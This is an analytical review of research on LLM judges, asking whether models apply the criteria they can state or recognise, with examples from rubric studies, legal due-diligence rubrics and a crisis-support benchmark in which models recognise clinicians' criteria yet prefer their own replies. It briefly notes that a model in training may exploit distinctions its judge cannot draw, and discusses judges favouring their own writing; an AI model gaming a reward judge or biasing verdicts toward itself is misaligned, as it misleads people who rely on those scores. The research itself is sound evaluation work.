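# Whether language models apply the criteria they can state when judging responses

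## What does it mean for a model to apply a criterion it can state?

In research on language models, a judge is a language model that evaluates text. It receives a response, usually written by another model, and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a yes or no on a single point, or a choice between two responses. The practice began in 2023 with the benchmark MT-Bench. *Autorubric* (2026), a paper on software for such judging, calls it the default approach for evaluating generated text at scale.

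Judges matter because people act on their verdicts without reading the responses. Many of those verdicts become benchmark scores. For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) collected the replies of 25 models to 718 simulated conversations with users in crisis, and a panel of three judges decided, criterion by criterion, which replies did what clinicians had asked for. Judges also supply rewards in training. When no program can check an answer, such as an essay or a piece of advice, developers can have a judge score the model's attempts and train the model to produce answers that score well. The single-response judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, returns an integer from 0 to 9. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a model in training may exploit any distinction its judge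 cannot draw.

A judge can score one response alone or compare two. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of judges on students' mathematics, associates pairwise comparison with collecting preferences, and single-response scoring with work that needs an absolute score, such as reward modelling or grading. Either format can force the judge to weigh criteria against each other. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for one number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together, so the judge has to decide how far to mark down a response that is clear but wrong. In a pairwise comparison, the judge often has to name a winner even when each response is better on a different criterion.

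A criterion is a standard that a response can meet or fail. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for judging a response. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) classify rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no propositions. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, uses atomic rubrics, with 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 dialogues. A rubric is self-generated when the judge writes its own criteria before judging.

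### Four abilities

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus, and adds that walking is free. Response B briefly recommends a single option. Only A meets the criterion "mentions what travel costs". An experimenter can test how a model handles that criterion with four different requests.

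| Ability | Request to the model | What success is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Stating | What makes a good answer to this question? | Awareness |
| Recognising | Which of these two responses mentions the cost? | Awareness |
| Choosing | Which of these two responses is better? | Operational use, if the mention of cost affects the choice |
| Following | Prefer the response that mentions the cost. Which is better? | Use on instruction |

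Criterion awareness includes both stating a criterion and recognising it, though a model may be able to do one without the other. For example, it may never list cost among the qualities of a good answer but still find the sentence about cost when asked. Neither ability shows whether the model applies the criterion when it is only asked to pick the better response. "Operational use" means that the criterion affects the model's choice even when nobody has named it.

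Following an instruction to apply a criterion is also a way of using it, but an easier one, because the instruction already establishes that the criterion counts, which is otherwise in doubt. A single correct verdict isn't enough to show that a model is following the instruction. Its verdict should also change when the instruction is reversed to "prefer the response that leaves cost out", and stay the same when the instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. A judge that picks A under both the original and the reversed instruction is picking A for some other reason.

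Some research designs already separate these abilities. *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for judging code, asks a judge which response better satisfies one named criterion, allows it to answer "tie" or "insufficient", and determines the overall preference in a separate step. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly separate perception (which response has more of some attribute, such as clarity or detail) from prioritisation (how much the attribute counts in the choice). They gave 50,013 response pairs to 21 judges, including Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-4-Scout, and asked about 87 attributes and the overall winner.

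Their results suggest that judges can recognise much the same qualities in two responses and still choose differently. Cao and colleagues excluded two judges whose choices depended heavily on the order of the responses, then looked at cases where two judges had picked different winners. The judges still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home-workout answers, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on the winner, yet all 19 rated the same answer as more specific. Agreement was lower on factual accuracy, at 64.2% in such cases. That is not far above the 50% expected by chance, so a wrong choice there may simply be a failure to recognise which response is more accurate.

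### The gap in numbers

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an experimenter has 100 pairs of responses, and in each pair exactly one response mentions the cost. Asked which response mentions it, the model picks the right one in 95 pairs. Asked in a separate conversation which response is better, it picks the one that mentions the cost in 40 pairs. The gap between awareness and choice is

95% − 40% = 55 percentage points.

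Behind the two rates stands a table that sorts each pair by both answers.

| | Chosen as better | Other response chosen as better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly picked as mentioning the cost | 38 | 57 | 95 |
| Not correctly picked | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The 57 pairs in the top row are the ones of interest because the model could tell which response met the criterion but chose the other. They make up 60% of the 95 pairs in which it answered the criterion question correctly. In the two pairs below the 38, the model did not identify the response that met the criterion but chose it anyway, and 57 − 2 gives the gap of 55 again. With the same totals of 95 and 40, the number of pairs in which the model recognised the response that met the criterion but chose the other could be anywhere from 55 to 60, so a study needs the answers for each pair and not just the two rates.

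A model that guessed on a two-way question would be right half the time, so we would expect 95 correct answers from one that knew 90 and guessed the other 10. The 40 is about two standard errors below the 50 expected from an even split, which hints that something about the responses that mention cost counts against them, perhaps the mention itself or something that comes with it.

A model can therefore make operational use of a criterion even if its rate of choosing responses that meet it is low. Suppose the experimenter now deletes the remark about cost from those 100 responses and asks again which is better, and the model picks the shortened responses in only 15 pairs (again an invented figure). The remark was then worth 25 choices on balance. The model used the criterion, but other things outweighed it in most pairs. If the count had stayed at 40, this test would have found no net effect.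 A model might also choose the response that mentions the cost in 90 pairs, show almost no gap, and still choose the same responses after the deletion because it was choosing by length. The gap measures how often the model's choice departs from the criterion. To learn whether the criterion affects the choice, one has to change whether a response meets it and check whether the verdict changes.

### Why a gap need not be an error

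A response can meet a criterion and still be the worse response overall. In the campus example, Pan and colleagues list four criteria. Response A meets two of them by naming two travel options and mentioning the cost, while Response B meets the other two by settling on one option and keeping to twelve words. If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. A judge can therefore know that A mentions the cost and still pick B without making a mistake, unless someone has specified how much mentioning the cost matters.

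Under Pan and colleagues' rule, a rubric supports a winner only if A's lead over B has the same sign under every weighting the rubric allows. The lead is the sum of *w*ₖ*x*ₖ, where *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k* and *x*ₖ is +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if they are level. Here it is +0.40 under one weighting and −0.40 under the other. When one response does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one, which Pan and colleagues call dominance, it wins under any positive weights, and a judge that picks the other response has gone against the rubric. When the criteria conflict and nobody has fixed the weights, the rubric does not determine a winner. A judge that names one anyway has added a premise of its own, which they call silent value completion.

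Such conflicts are common. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges of responses to prompts with images, contains 425 prompts for which people judged the responses on one criterion at a time. On 315 of them, different criteria favored different responses. If a rubric has no weights, the judge has to decide which criterion matters more in each of these cases.

Pan and colleagues also tested how judges handle the two situations. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, they gave six open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4-14B, OLMo-Hybrid-7B, GLM-4-9B and EXAONE-4.0-32B) the exact result on each criterion and told them not to name a winner when criteria conflicted. All six judged all 2,566 dominance cases correctly, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. These are small models, and reasoning helps a great deal. Three models with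 reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts. When the six models had to read the responses themselves, their accuracy on dominance cases fell to between 45% and 75%, so some wrong verdicts start with how a model reads the responses, before it weighs the criteria.

Whether a given gap is an error depends on a standard from outside the model. Rein and colleagues asked models which of two crisis messages was better and, separately, which one satisfied a clinician's criterion. They leave open whose judgment is clinically right.

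### Controls

A gap of 55 points could mean that the model gives the criterion no weight, or that another criterion outweighs it. It could also come from the order or length of the responses, or from chance. Four controls help distinguish these explanations.

The most useful test matches the two responses in every other respect, so that nothing else can outweigh the criterion. The cleanest way to do this is with a minimal edit, which changes only what bears on the criterion in a single response, and then to compare the verdicts before and after. Chen, Chen and colleagues did this with scientific claims, using the criterion of whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. Some of their edits changed the right answer, for instance by removing a hedge or widening the population that a claim covers, while others, such as a change of format or register, did not. Three people labelled all 478 edited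 items, and the comparison included an edit only if a majority agreed that it had changed or preserved the right answer as intended.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that, across seven judges, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of irrelevant edits and changed under only 31.9% of relevant ones. The cut-off between verdicts was set so that irrelevant edits rarely changed them. A judge that always returned the same verdict would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, so steadiness alone is not evidence that a judge is applying a criterion.

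A judge that always picks the first response will, when each pair is shown in both orders, pick the one that meets the criterion half the time. If it scores 95% on the recognition question, the gap is 45 points, even though the judge has no preference between the responses. Evaluators can avoid this by asking about each pair in both orders and counting a preference only when the same response wins both times. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) show in *Reliability without Validity* that repeating the same question is not a substitute. They tested 21 judges and measured position bias as the distance of the first response's win rate from one half. It was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, although the last two gave almost perfectly consistent answers from run to run. The newest judges in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, date from early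 2026 and already have successors, so the figures would need to be checked again for newer models.

Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer responses, with correlations below 0.011 for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026), however, reports that the effect differs between model families and that preferences for formatting style can be large, so it is worth measuring both in the judge being tested. Matching length by padding the shorter response works poorly. When Chen, Chen and colleagues tried it, filler such as "as is well known" added new claims, and annotators could not reliably agree on whether the longer versions kept the same meaning, so the researchers dropped the edits that added length. It seems safer to select pairs that are already close in length, though a remark about cost will always take up some words.

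The last control is to repeat the same judgment, which measures the noise floor, or how often the verdict changes when nothing else does. This rate depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. Experimenters cannot always choose the lower setting, since the service that Rein and colleagues used accepted only temperature 1 for the GPT-5.6 and Claude models.

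Noise pulls any rate towards 50%, so it can produce a gap by itself. Suppose a model's settled preference matched the criterion in 95 of 100 pairs, but 30 verdicts changed on a repeat. If errors are independent between runs, each verdict has about an 18% chance of departing from the settled preference, and the observed rate falls to about 78%. Noise alone would then produce a gap of about 17 points, which is substantial but well short of 55.

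All of this assumes that the open question comes in a fresh conversation, before anyone has mentioned the criterion. An earlier verdict in the context, or a user who disagrees, can also change the model's next verdict.

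## Can models state the criteria that decide which response is better?

Models are much better at listing sensible criteria for a good response than at putting the important ones first or including the ones that decide between two responses. An experimenter can get a list just by asking the model, but assessing it is harder because almost any list of virtues sounds reasonable.

### Writing a rubric and applying it

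In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write rubrics and then score texts with them. Their procedure, GER-Eval, separates the two stages so that researchers can distinguish a poor rubric from a good one applied poorly. The model first receives a description of the task and writes a set of criteria, each with a name, a description, a scale and scoring instructions. It then scores each text separately, one criterion at a time. For example, GPT-4o wrote a "Creativity" criterion for a dataset of assistant responses, defined it by whether the response introduces novel ideas, gave it a scale from 1 to 5, and later gave one response a 4.

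Siro and colleagues used 50 items from each of four existing datasets: replies in open-ended conversation (USR), assistant responses to instructions (HelpSteer2), summaries of news articles (SummEval) and summaries of biomedical papers (SumPubMed). Each dataset already contained human scores on criteria that people had chosen. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B. All five date from 2024 and have since had successors.

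The models wrote five to eight criteria per dataset. GPT-4o then labelled each one with the human criterion it matched, if any. When the models had seen only the task description, 78% of their distinct criteria matched a human one on average. When they had also seen sample responses, some good and some bad, the average was 77%.

These percentages give the share of the model's criteria that people had also chosen, not the share of the human criteria that the model found. A model that wrote only "coherence" and "fluency" for the news summaries would score 100%, even though people also rated those summaries on relevance and on consistency with the article. An unmatched criterion is also not necessarily a bad one. People did not rate "creativity" in HelpSteer2 (they rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), but someone who had asked for a story might well care about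 it.

Siro and colleagues measured how consistently a model applied a rubric by having it score the same texts twice, once with the rubric alone and once with a few scored examples added to the prompt. When models wrote their own rubrics, the two sets of scores agreed 69% of the time on average. On the biomedical summaries alone, agreement was 92% for GPT-4o and 41% for GPT-4o-mini. Scoring ran at temperature 0, so most of the disagreement presumably comes from the added examples rather than chance.

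A model does not seem to apply criteria it wrote any more consistently than criteria it was given. *Learning to Judge* concludes that models interpret their own rubrics more effectively than human ones, but the averages don't support this. The two sets of scores agreed more often with human rubrics (71% of the time), and their average correlation was slightly higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the models' own rubrics.

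Models can score consistently and still disagree with humans. When models used human-written rubrics without examples, their scores had rank correlations with human scores of 0.77 to 0.81 for conversational replies, but −0.09 to 0.30 for biomedical summaries. Siro and colleagues made this comparison only for the human-written rubrics, so their results don't show whether a model judges better or worse when it writes its own.

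The rubrics also varied from model to model. For the assistant responses, GPT-4o added a criterion for tone, Llama added empathy and conversational flow, and Mixtral added originality. To test whether different models apply the same criterion in the same way, Siro and colleagues took the rubrics that GPT-4o and Llama had written for two of the datasets and had the other models use them too. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all judges give each text the same score and close to 0 when they agree no better than chance.

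Agreement on conversational replies ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 for Llama's criteria and from 0.40 (creativity) to 0.78 (depth) for GPT-4o's. On biomedical summaries, no criterion from either rubric reached 0.20. Human criteria did little better there, at 0.10 to 0.31, so the disagreement seems to depend more on the kind of text than on who wrote the rubric. Agreement may also have been low because the summaries were too similar in quality for any judge to separate. Two models can both include "accuracy" in their rubrics and still disagree about which summaries are accurate. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that judges making pairwise comparisons agreed less often about factual accuracy than about other attributes.

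### Choosing from a long list

Reproducing the checklist that an experienced lawyer would use for one particular deal is much harder than listing half a dozen general virtues, because many items on the checklist depend on details buried in the documents. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests this with due diligence tasks from Harvey LAB, an open-source benchmark of legal work in which every task comes with source documents and a rubric that senior practitioners wrote. Due diligence is the set of checks that precede a merger, an acquisition or a large contract. One task is to write a memo on a vendor, based on eight documents that include a draft services agreement and internal emails. The expert rubric for that memo has 73 criteria, one of which requires the executive summary to give the total contract value of $43.2 million.

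Karkehabadi and colleagues developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, which had 58 to 73 expert criteria each. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model that has a successor, wrote criteria without seeing the expert rubric. An expert criterion counted as covered if the same model judged that a generated criterion expressed the same requirement. Recall is the share of expert criteria covered.

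When asked for a rubric in a single call, the model reached an average recall of 78% across the three kinds of task. To find more criteria, the researchers had it search the documents freely, provision by provision, by following each named entity across documents, and by starting from each stated fact. A further pass added figures and names that the draft criteria lacked. Together these produced between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task and raised recall to 87%. Each new way of searching added 6 to 10 points, whereas generating more criteria in the existing ways added at most 1.5, so how much a model can state depends a good deal on how it is asked. The larger pool isn't entirely the model's own work, because the 16 development tasks had also supplied 119 templates for recurring calculations.

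A reviewer can't use 400 criteria, so the researchers ranked the candidates. Without using the expert rubric, they scored each candidate by its average similarity in meaning to its five nearest neighbours in the pool, on the assumption that a requirement that recurs often probably matters. For comparison, they built a second ranking using the expert rubric, adding at each step the candidate that covered the most expert criteria still uncovered. Nobody could use that ranking in practice, since it requires already having the expert rubric, but it shows how much of the rubric a short selection from the pool could cover.

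| Criteria kept | Recall, ranked by similarity | Recall, ranked with the expert rubric | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% | 36.8 |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% | 57.3 |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% | 52.7 |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% | 15.4 |

In the corporate governance task, the top 60 candidates by similarity covered 22 of the 59 expert criteria. With the expert rubric as a guide, 30 candidates were enough to cover 51 of them.

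Karkehabadi and colleagues take this as evidence that rubric construction is limited by ranking, not generation. But the ranking uses a score from a small embedding model, not GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment. The score favors candidates that have close paraphrases, so the top of the list probably contains a lot of repetition. It is also a weak guide to relevance. Given one candidate that matches an expert criterion and one that matches none, it ranks the matching one higher only about 66% of the time. The 52.7-point gap may therefore be mostly due to this score, and a better selector might close much of it.

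In the same paper, the researchers also had a model select criteria, either by pruning candidates one at a time or by picking one to represent each cluster of similar candidates. Both methods lowered the F1 score by 0.098 compared with keeping the whole pool. F1 combines recall with the share of retained criteria that match an expert criterion. Dropping the 30% of candidates with the lowest similarity scores raised it by 0.066. The model had discarded less common criteria that the experts had included. So a model can apparently write down a criterion that experts consider necessary and then discard it when asked which criteria to keep.

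I would not put much weight on the exact sizes, because there were four test tasks and no human checked which criteria matched. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the criteria and judged whether they expressed what the experts meant. Another group of lawyers might also have written a different rubric, and a generated criterion that matches nothing in this one could still be worth checking.

### What stated criteria leave out

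Comparing a model's list with an expert's is also limited because the expert's list may itself omit what decides people's choices. Testing for such omissions requires data on the choices. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, assembled 2.8 million texts with records of how people had treated them, such as editors' acceptances, prizes, upvotes and citations. They then compared how well stated criteria predict those outcomes with how well a model predicts them after learning directly from the texts and outcomes.

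The researchers collected the criteria in rounds. A language model was given a sample of texts with their outcomes and proposed criteria that might explain why the outcomes differed. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored the texts on each criterion, and a statistical model combined the scores into a prediction. In the next round, the first model was given the texts that the statistical model had predicted wrongly, and it proposed more criteria. The search ended when new rounds added almost nothing. For stories posted to the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, the most useful criteria included "no stumbles read aloud" and "micro-tension keeps pages turning". The researchers also wrote programs to check the criteria that code can test, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass.

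For comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the texts and outcomes, with and without the criterion scores, and used whichever version predicted better, which they call the full model. Its predictions don't have to rest on criteria stated in words, so if it predicts better than the criteria do, it may have learned something they leave out.

The measure of prediction is the AUC (area under the curve). Draw one text that people preferred and one that they did not. The AUC is the probability that the predictor gives the preferred text the higher score, so guessing yields 0.5 and perfect prediction yields 1. Spangher and colleagues write VA for the verifiable and articulable criteria together, and VAT for the full model, where T stands for tacit. The relative gap is

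(AUC_VAT − AUC_VA) / (AUC_VAT − 0.5).

If the full model has an AUC of 0.80 and the stated criteria have an AUC of 0.74, the relative gap is 0.06 / 0.30, or 20%. The full model's AUC is 0.30 above the 0.50 expected from guessing, and predictions from the stated criteria lose a fifth of that advantage. Dividing by the advantage over guessing matters because some choices are hard for any model to predict. With AUCs of 0.62 and 0.56, the difference is still 0.06, but the relative gap is 0.06 / 0.12, or 50%.

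A gap could simply mean that the search stopped too early. For the r/WritingPrompts stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve seemed to be levelling off at 0.668. The full model reached 0.792. To allow for criteria nobody had proposed yet, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If *μ* is the share of proposals in the last round that were new, and *G* is the gain in AUC from the search so far, the allowance for undiscovered criteria is

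*G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*).

For the stories, *μ* was 0.367 and *G* was 0.015, so the allowance is about 0.009, far too little to reach 0.792. The calculation assumes that valuable criteria tend to turn up early. The researchers tested this by cutting searches short and comparing the allowance with what later rounds added. The allowance covered the later gains in 18 of 30 cases, and in 13 of the 16 where the search had run for at least three rounds. The paper's main text gives the figure as all 30, but the results in its appendix contradict this. The allowance is therefore better read as a reasonable estimate than as a strict upper limit.

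The relative gaps below are calculated from the paper's AUCs. The middle column uses criteria from the researchers' own search. The right-hand column pools these with criteria from three other published discovery methods and adds the allowance. The two columns also differ in how the researchers split and scored the data.

| What the predictor has to pick out | Relative gap, own search | Relative gap, all methods plus allowance |
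|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics solutions that take the reference approach | 5% | 4% |
| Public comments that a government agency answered | 12% | 8% |
| Jokes with many upvotes | 15% | 5% |
| Papers with many citations | 42% | 31% |
| Stories with many upvotes | 43% | 27% |
| Mathematics answers that the asker accepted | 8% | 47% |
| Staff picks in a television hashtag game | 13% | 66% |

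Stated criteria are nearly sufficient in the first three rows. The mathematics solutions are a special case because the outcome there is whether a solution resembles a reference solution, which a stated standard should capture. Spangher and colleagues had expected humor to be among the hardest fields to put into words, yet criteria such as "misdirection/reveal" account for most of what the full model can predict about jokes. For citations and story upvotes, however, the criteria fail to account for a quarter or more of the predictable preference on either calculation.

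The last two rows differ so much between columns that I don't think they support any conclusion about to what extent criteria are enough. The hashtag game had only 80 winning entries among 924, which may explain part of the difference there, but the mathematics answers had no such shortage.

The paper's claim that finding more criteria does not close the gaps is true for most tasks, but the extra criteria do shrink them. On the thirteen tasks where all the methods could be compared on the same data, the average relative gap was 38% with the models' own criteria alone and 21% with all the criteria pooled and the allowance added. No experts wrote rubrics specifically for the study, and a good editor might have supplied criteria that the automated searches missed.

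The full model might also predict well by using irrelevant signals, such as genre or the year of posting. The researchers looked for such signals and subtracted everything that the ones they found could predict. On the stories, this lowered the full model's AUC to 0.738, still well above that of the criteria. In predicting which papers a machine-learning conference accepted, it lowered the AUC to 0.654, slightly below the criteria's 0.668, so the original gap there may have little to do with tacit standards.

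Alternatively, the criteria may be adequate and the judge may apply them poorly. With the same 45 criteria for stories, the AUC was 0.619 with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and 0.660 with Gemma-4-31B. On two other tasks, pooling the scores of seven judges improved on Gemma alone by at most 0.005. But all these judges were open-weight models and none was tuned for step-by-step reasoning, so it is unknown how well a leading model of late 2026 would apply the same criteria.

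Two annotators looked for what was common to texts that scored high with the full model but not on the criteria. They pointed to clear writing, twists and novelty. These qualities can all be named, which is some evidence against the idea that the missing part cannot be stated. A model can easily write "the story is original" in a rubric, but the judge must then tell which stories are original, and that depends on what the forum's readers have already seen many times. When Spangher and colleagues tried to turn such observations into further criteria, they recovered at most 0.025 of AUC. At least part of the apparent failure to state criteria may therefore come from the judge not recognising when a text meets them.

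Whatever its source, the gap affects which text is chosen. In one test, the criteria and the full model were each used to choose the best text from the same group. When the two choices differed for papers, the full model's choice was the highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the criteria's choice. For stories, the ratio was 1.5 to 1.

### From a list to a choice

These are human choices, and the criteria a model lists may explain its own verdicts better or worse. Still, the results suggest that "the model can state the criterion" should mean something more specific than it usually does. In the campus example, a model could list all four criteria and still not have settled which response is better. Its list could conflict with its verdict only if it had also weighted the criteria, or if one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on one. Even then, the model might be choosing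 based on something real that the list omits, as the readers of r/WritingPrompts seem to do.

A self-generated rubric is therefore an awkward starting point for measuring the gap between a model's awareness of a criterion and its use of it. The comparison is cleaner when someone other than the model supplies the criterion and has reason to think it should decide the case. The model then only has to recognise the criterion, not think of it or rank it against others.

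## Does a model prefer the response that meets a criterion it can recognise?

Models usually don't prefer the response that meets a criterion they can recognise, at least when the other response is their own. The most direct test so far comes from DistressBench, a crisis-support benchmark by Rein and colleagues, in which clinicians supplied the criteria. The researchers paired replies that had failed a criterion with replies that met it, then asked the model that had written each failed reply which of the two was the better message to send. The models mostly chose their own. When the researchers showed them the criterion and asked which reply met it, the models nearly always picked the other one.

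### How the probe works

Each conversation in the benchmark has its own rubric, with criteria weighted from 1 to 20. In the paper's illustrative example, a user writes that everything feels heavy and asks what the point of trying is. One criterion, with a weight of 18, is that the reply provides the American 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. Another, with a weight of 12, is that the reply acknowledges the user's pain without treating hopelessness as a fact.

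The criteria fall into seven dimensions. Five cover what a reply should do: identify the distress, respond with compassion, help reduce the distress (de-escalation), point to suitable resources, and say that the model is not a clinician. The other two cover what it should avoid: harmful suggestions and moralizing. Models rarely fail those two, so most failures are omissions.

Each conversation comes with a reference reply. For 659 of the 718 conversations, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite drafted the reference using the rubric, and a clinician revised it. Clinicians wrote the rest from scratch. The references meet 98.7% of the weighted criteria, compared with 71.4% for the median model, which had not seen the rubric.

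If a reply lacks a crisis line, we can't tell from the reply alone whether the model failed to recognise that the line was missing or left it out for some other reason. To separate these cases, Rein and colleagues showed 22 of their 25 models the replies those models had written months earlier. The other three models were no longer available. The 22 included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Muse Spark 1.3 and Qwen3.8 Max, and some of the 22 already have successors.

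The researchers drew criteria from 120 conversations. For each criterion, all three judges on the benchmark's panel had to agree that the model's reply had failed it and the reference had met it. The researchers took at most two criteria per conversation and balanced them across dimensions, because eligible disclaimer criteria outnumbered those for compassion by about seven to one. This produced 3,922 units, each pairing one model's reply with one criterion it had failed. The probe has six parts, or arms.

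| Arm | What the model receives | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Its own failed reply and the reference, in random order, without the rubric | Says which is the better message and what the better one does differently (twice per pair) |
| B | The same pair and the text of one criterion | Says which reply satisfies the criterion |
| C | Its own failed reply and another model's reply that met the criterion | Says which is the better message |
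| D | Two replies that both fail the criterion, or a deliberately weak reply and the reference | Says which is the better message |
| E | 15% of the pairs from arm A, with the positions swapped | Answers as in arm A |
| F | Its own earlier account of what was missing, in 300 conversations | Writes the reply it would now send |

Arms A and B correspond to "choosing" and "recognising" in the campus example. The panel had to be unanimous, so the pairs leave out borderline cases. In an unselected set, models would probably fail more often to recognise which reply meets the criterion.

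### What the models chose

Rein and colleagues sort a model's answers in arms A and B into four categories. If the model prefers the reference and also picks it when shown the criterion, they count a production gap when the model's explanation had already named the missing behavior, and an implicit preference when it had not. If the model prefers its own reply, they count a standard divergence when it correctly picks the reference as satisfying the criterion, and a discrimination limit when it cannot identify which reply does.

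The researchers report each outcome as a share of forfeited weight, which is the total weight of the failed criteria. A missing crisis line with a weight of 18 therefore counts one and a half times as much as a failure with a weight of 12.

| Dimension | Units | Production gap | Implicit preference | Standard divergence | Discrimination limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 1,219 | 0.5% | 4.3% | 88.5% | 6.7% |
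| De-escalation | 1,062 | 7.3% | 1.9% | 88.6% | 2.3% |
| Actionable resources | 642 | 9.1% | 1.6% | 85.1% | 4.2% |
| Identification | 336 | 5.9% | 11.4% | 79.2% | 3.5% |
| Compassionate engagement | 238 | 12.0% | 5.1% | 77.3% | 5.6% |
| All | 3,687 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 85.0% | 4.1% |

The total includes 190 units outside the five dimensions listed, presumably from the two dimensions that cover harmful suggestions and moralizing. The 95% confidence interval for standard divergence is 81.9% to 87.9%.

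Measured by weight, the models recognised the compliant reply about 96% of the time but preferred it 11% of the time. When they recognised it, they still chose their own reply in almost nine cases out of ten.

These figures leave out 235 units in which the verdict was unstable, depended on the order of the replies, or favored the reference even though the model got the criterion question wrong. If all 235 counted against standard divergence, it would still cover roughly 80% of the units. (The 3,687 units in the table come from 21 models, because the researchers excluded one as a poor evaluator. Since 3,922 minus 235 is exactly 3,687, the larger figure seems to leave that model out already, although the paper gives it for 22.)

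The disclaimer row is the least informative. The prompt for drafting rubrics listed all seven dimensions, so every draft contained a disclaimer criterion whether or not the conversation needed one. Clinicians kept most of these criteria but cut their weight to about 5% of the total. A model's preference for a reply without a disclaimer may therefore be close to the clinicians' priorities. But the result does not depend on this row, because standard divergence is at least 77% in every other row.

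Replies that fail a resources criterion usually still point the user to some help. In a separate analysis, Rein and colleagues sampled 200 conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis but missed a resource that the clinician had asked for. The model had offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and had named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77.0%. If the probe's pairs are similar, a model that prefers its own reply is mostly choosing general advice to get help over the specific service or safety step in the rubric.

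### Chance, weak judging and length

The models' verdicts were very stable. Two independent runs of arm A agreed in 98.8% of 2,363 conversations, and swapping the replies' positions changed 5.9% of verdicts on average. Replacing a reply with another sampled from the same model left the verdict unchanged in 95.3% of cases, so the preference does not depend on one particular wording. Noise and position bias together could explain only a small part of the 85-point gap.

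The models might also be bad at judging crisis support. To check, Rein and colleagues gave each model 32 pairs, each containing the reference and a deliberately weak reply. All but one model chose the reference at least 29 times. Llama 4 Maverick chose it only 21 times, which is not clearly better than guessing, and was dropped from the results. Claude Fable 5.1 got 12 right in a first set of 16 pairs, which would have missed the same cut-off, but it got 30 of 32 right in the larger set.

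Llama 4 Maverick also sits on the three-judge panel that decided which replies had failed. This overlap is less of a concern because applying one stated criterion is a different task from picking the better of two replies, and a panel with none of the same judges ranked the 25 models almost identically. The other 21 models do choose the reference when the alternative is bad enough, so they do not reject replies like the reference outright.

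Length has a modest effect on which reply models prefer. Rein and colleagues sorted 2,246 conversations into five groups by the length of the reference relative to the model's own reply. Models preferred the reference 5.3% of the time in the group where it was relatively shortest and 15.8% of the time in the group where it was relatively longest. In the 607 conversations where the two replies were within 20% of each other in length, models preferred their own in 92.8%.

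### Do models simply favor their own replies?

The models were not told which reply was theirs, but a judge can favor its own writing anyway. This tendency varies widely between judges. On one set of prompts in *UDA* (2025), a paper on correcting bias in pairwise judging, it ranged from −38% for a judge that rated its own answers lower than other judges did to +90% for one that rated them higher.

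In the floor pairs in arm D, neither reply meets the criterion, so the criterion gives no reason to choose either. Three models never chose the alternative in these pairs, and one always did. Rein and colleagues therefore warn against comparing raw preference rates between models and look instead at how far each model's rate is above its own floor. But the four outcomes in the table depend on the raw choices. For the three models that never chose the alternative, preferring their own reply to the reference is weak evidence about how they treat the criterion, because they seem to choose their own reply regardless of the criterion.

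The researchers offer one argument against self-preference. In arm C, models chose a compliant reply 27.7% of the time when it came from a model of the same family and 33.9% of the time when it came from another family. If models preferred a familiar style, we would expect the same-family rate to be higher. But this test is indirect. A model's own reply is still more familiar to it than a reply from another model in its family, and models in the same family may share weaknesses unrelated to style. A better check would be to show each pair to a model that wrote neither reply. If that model also preferred the failed reply to the reference, self-preference could not be the explanation.

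### What is wrong with the reference?

Part of the gap concerns the reference reply and not the missing behavior. When the alternative was another model's compliant reply, models preferred it 34.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the reference. (The figures for the same family and for other families cannot average to 34.0%, so they presumably come from a slightly different set of pairs.)

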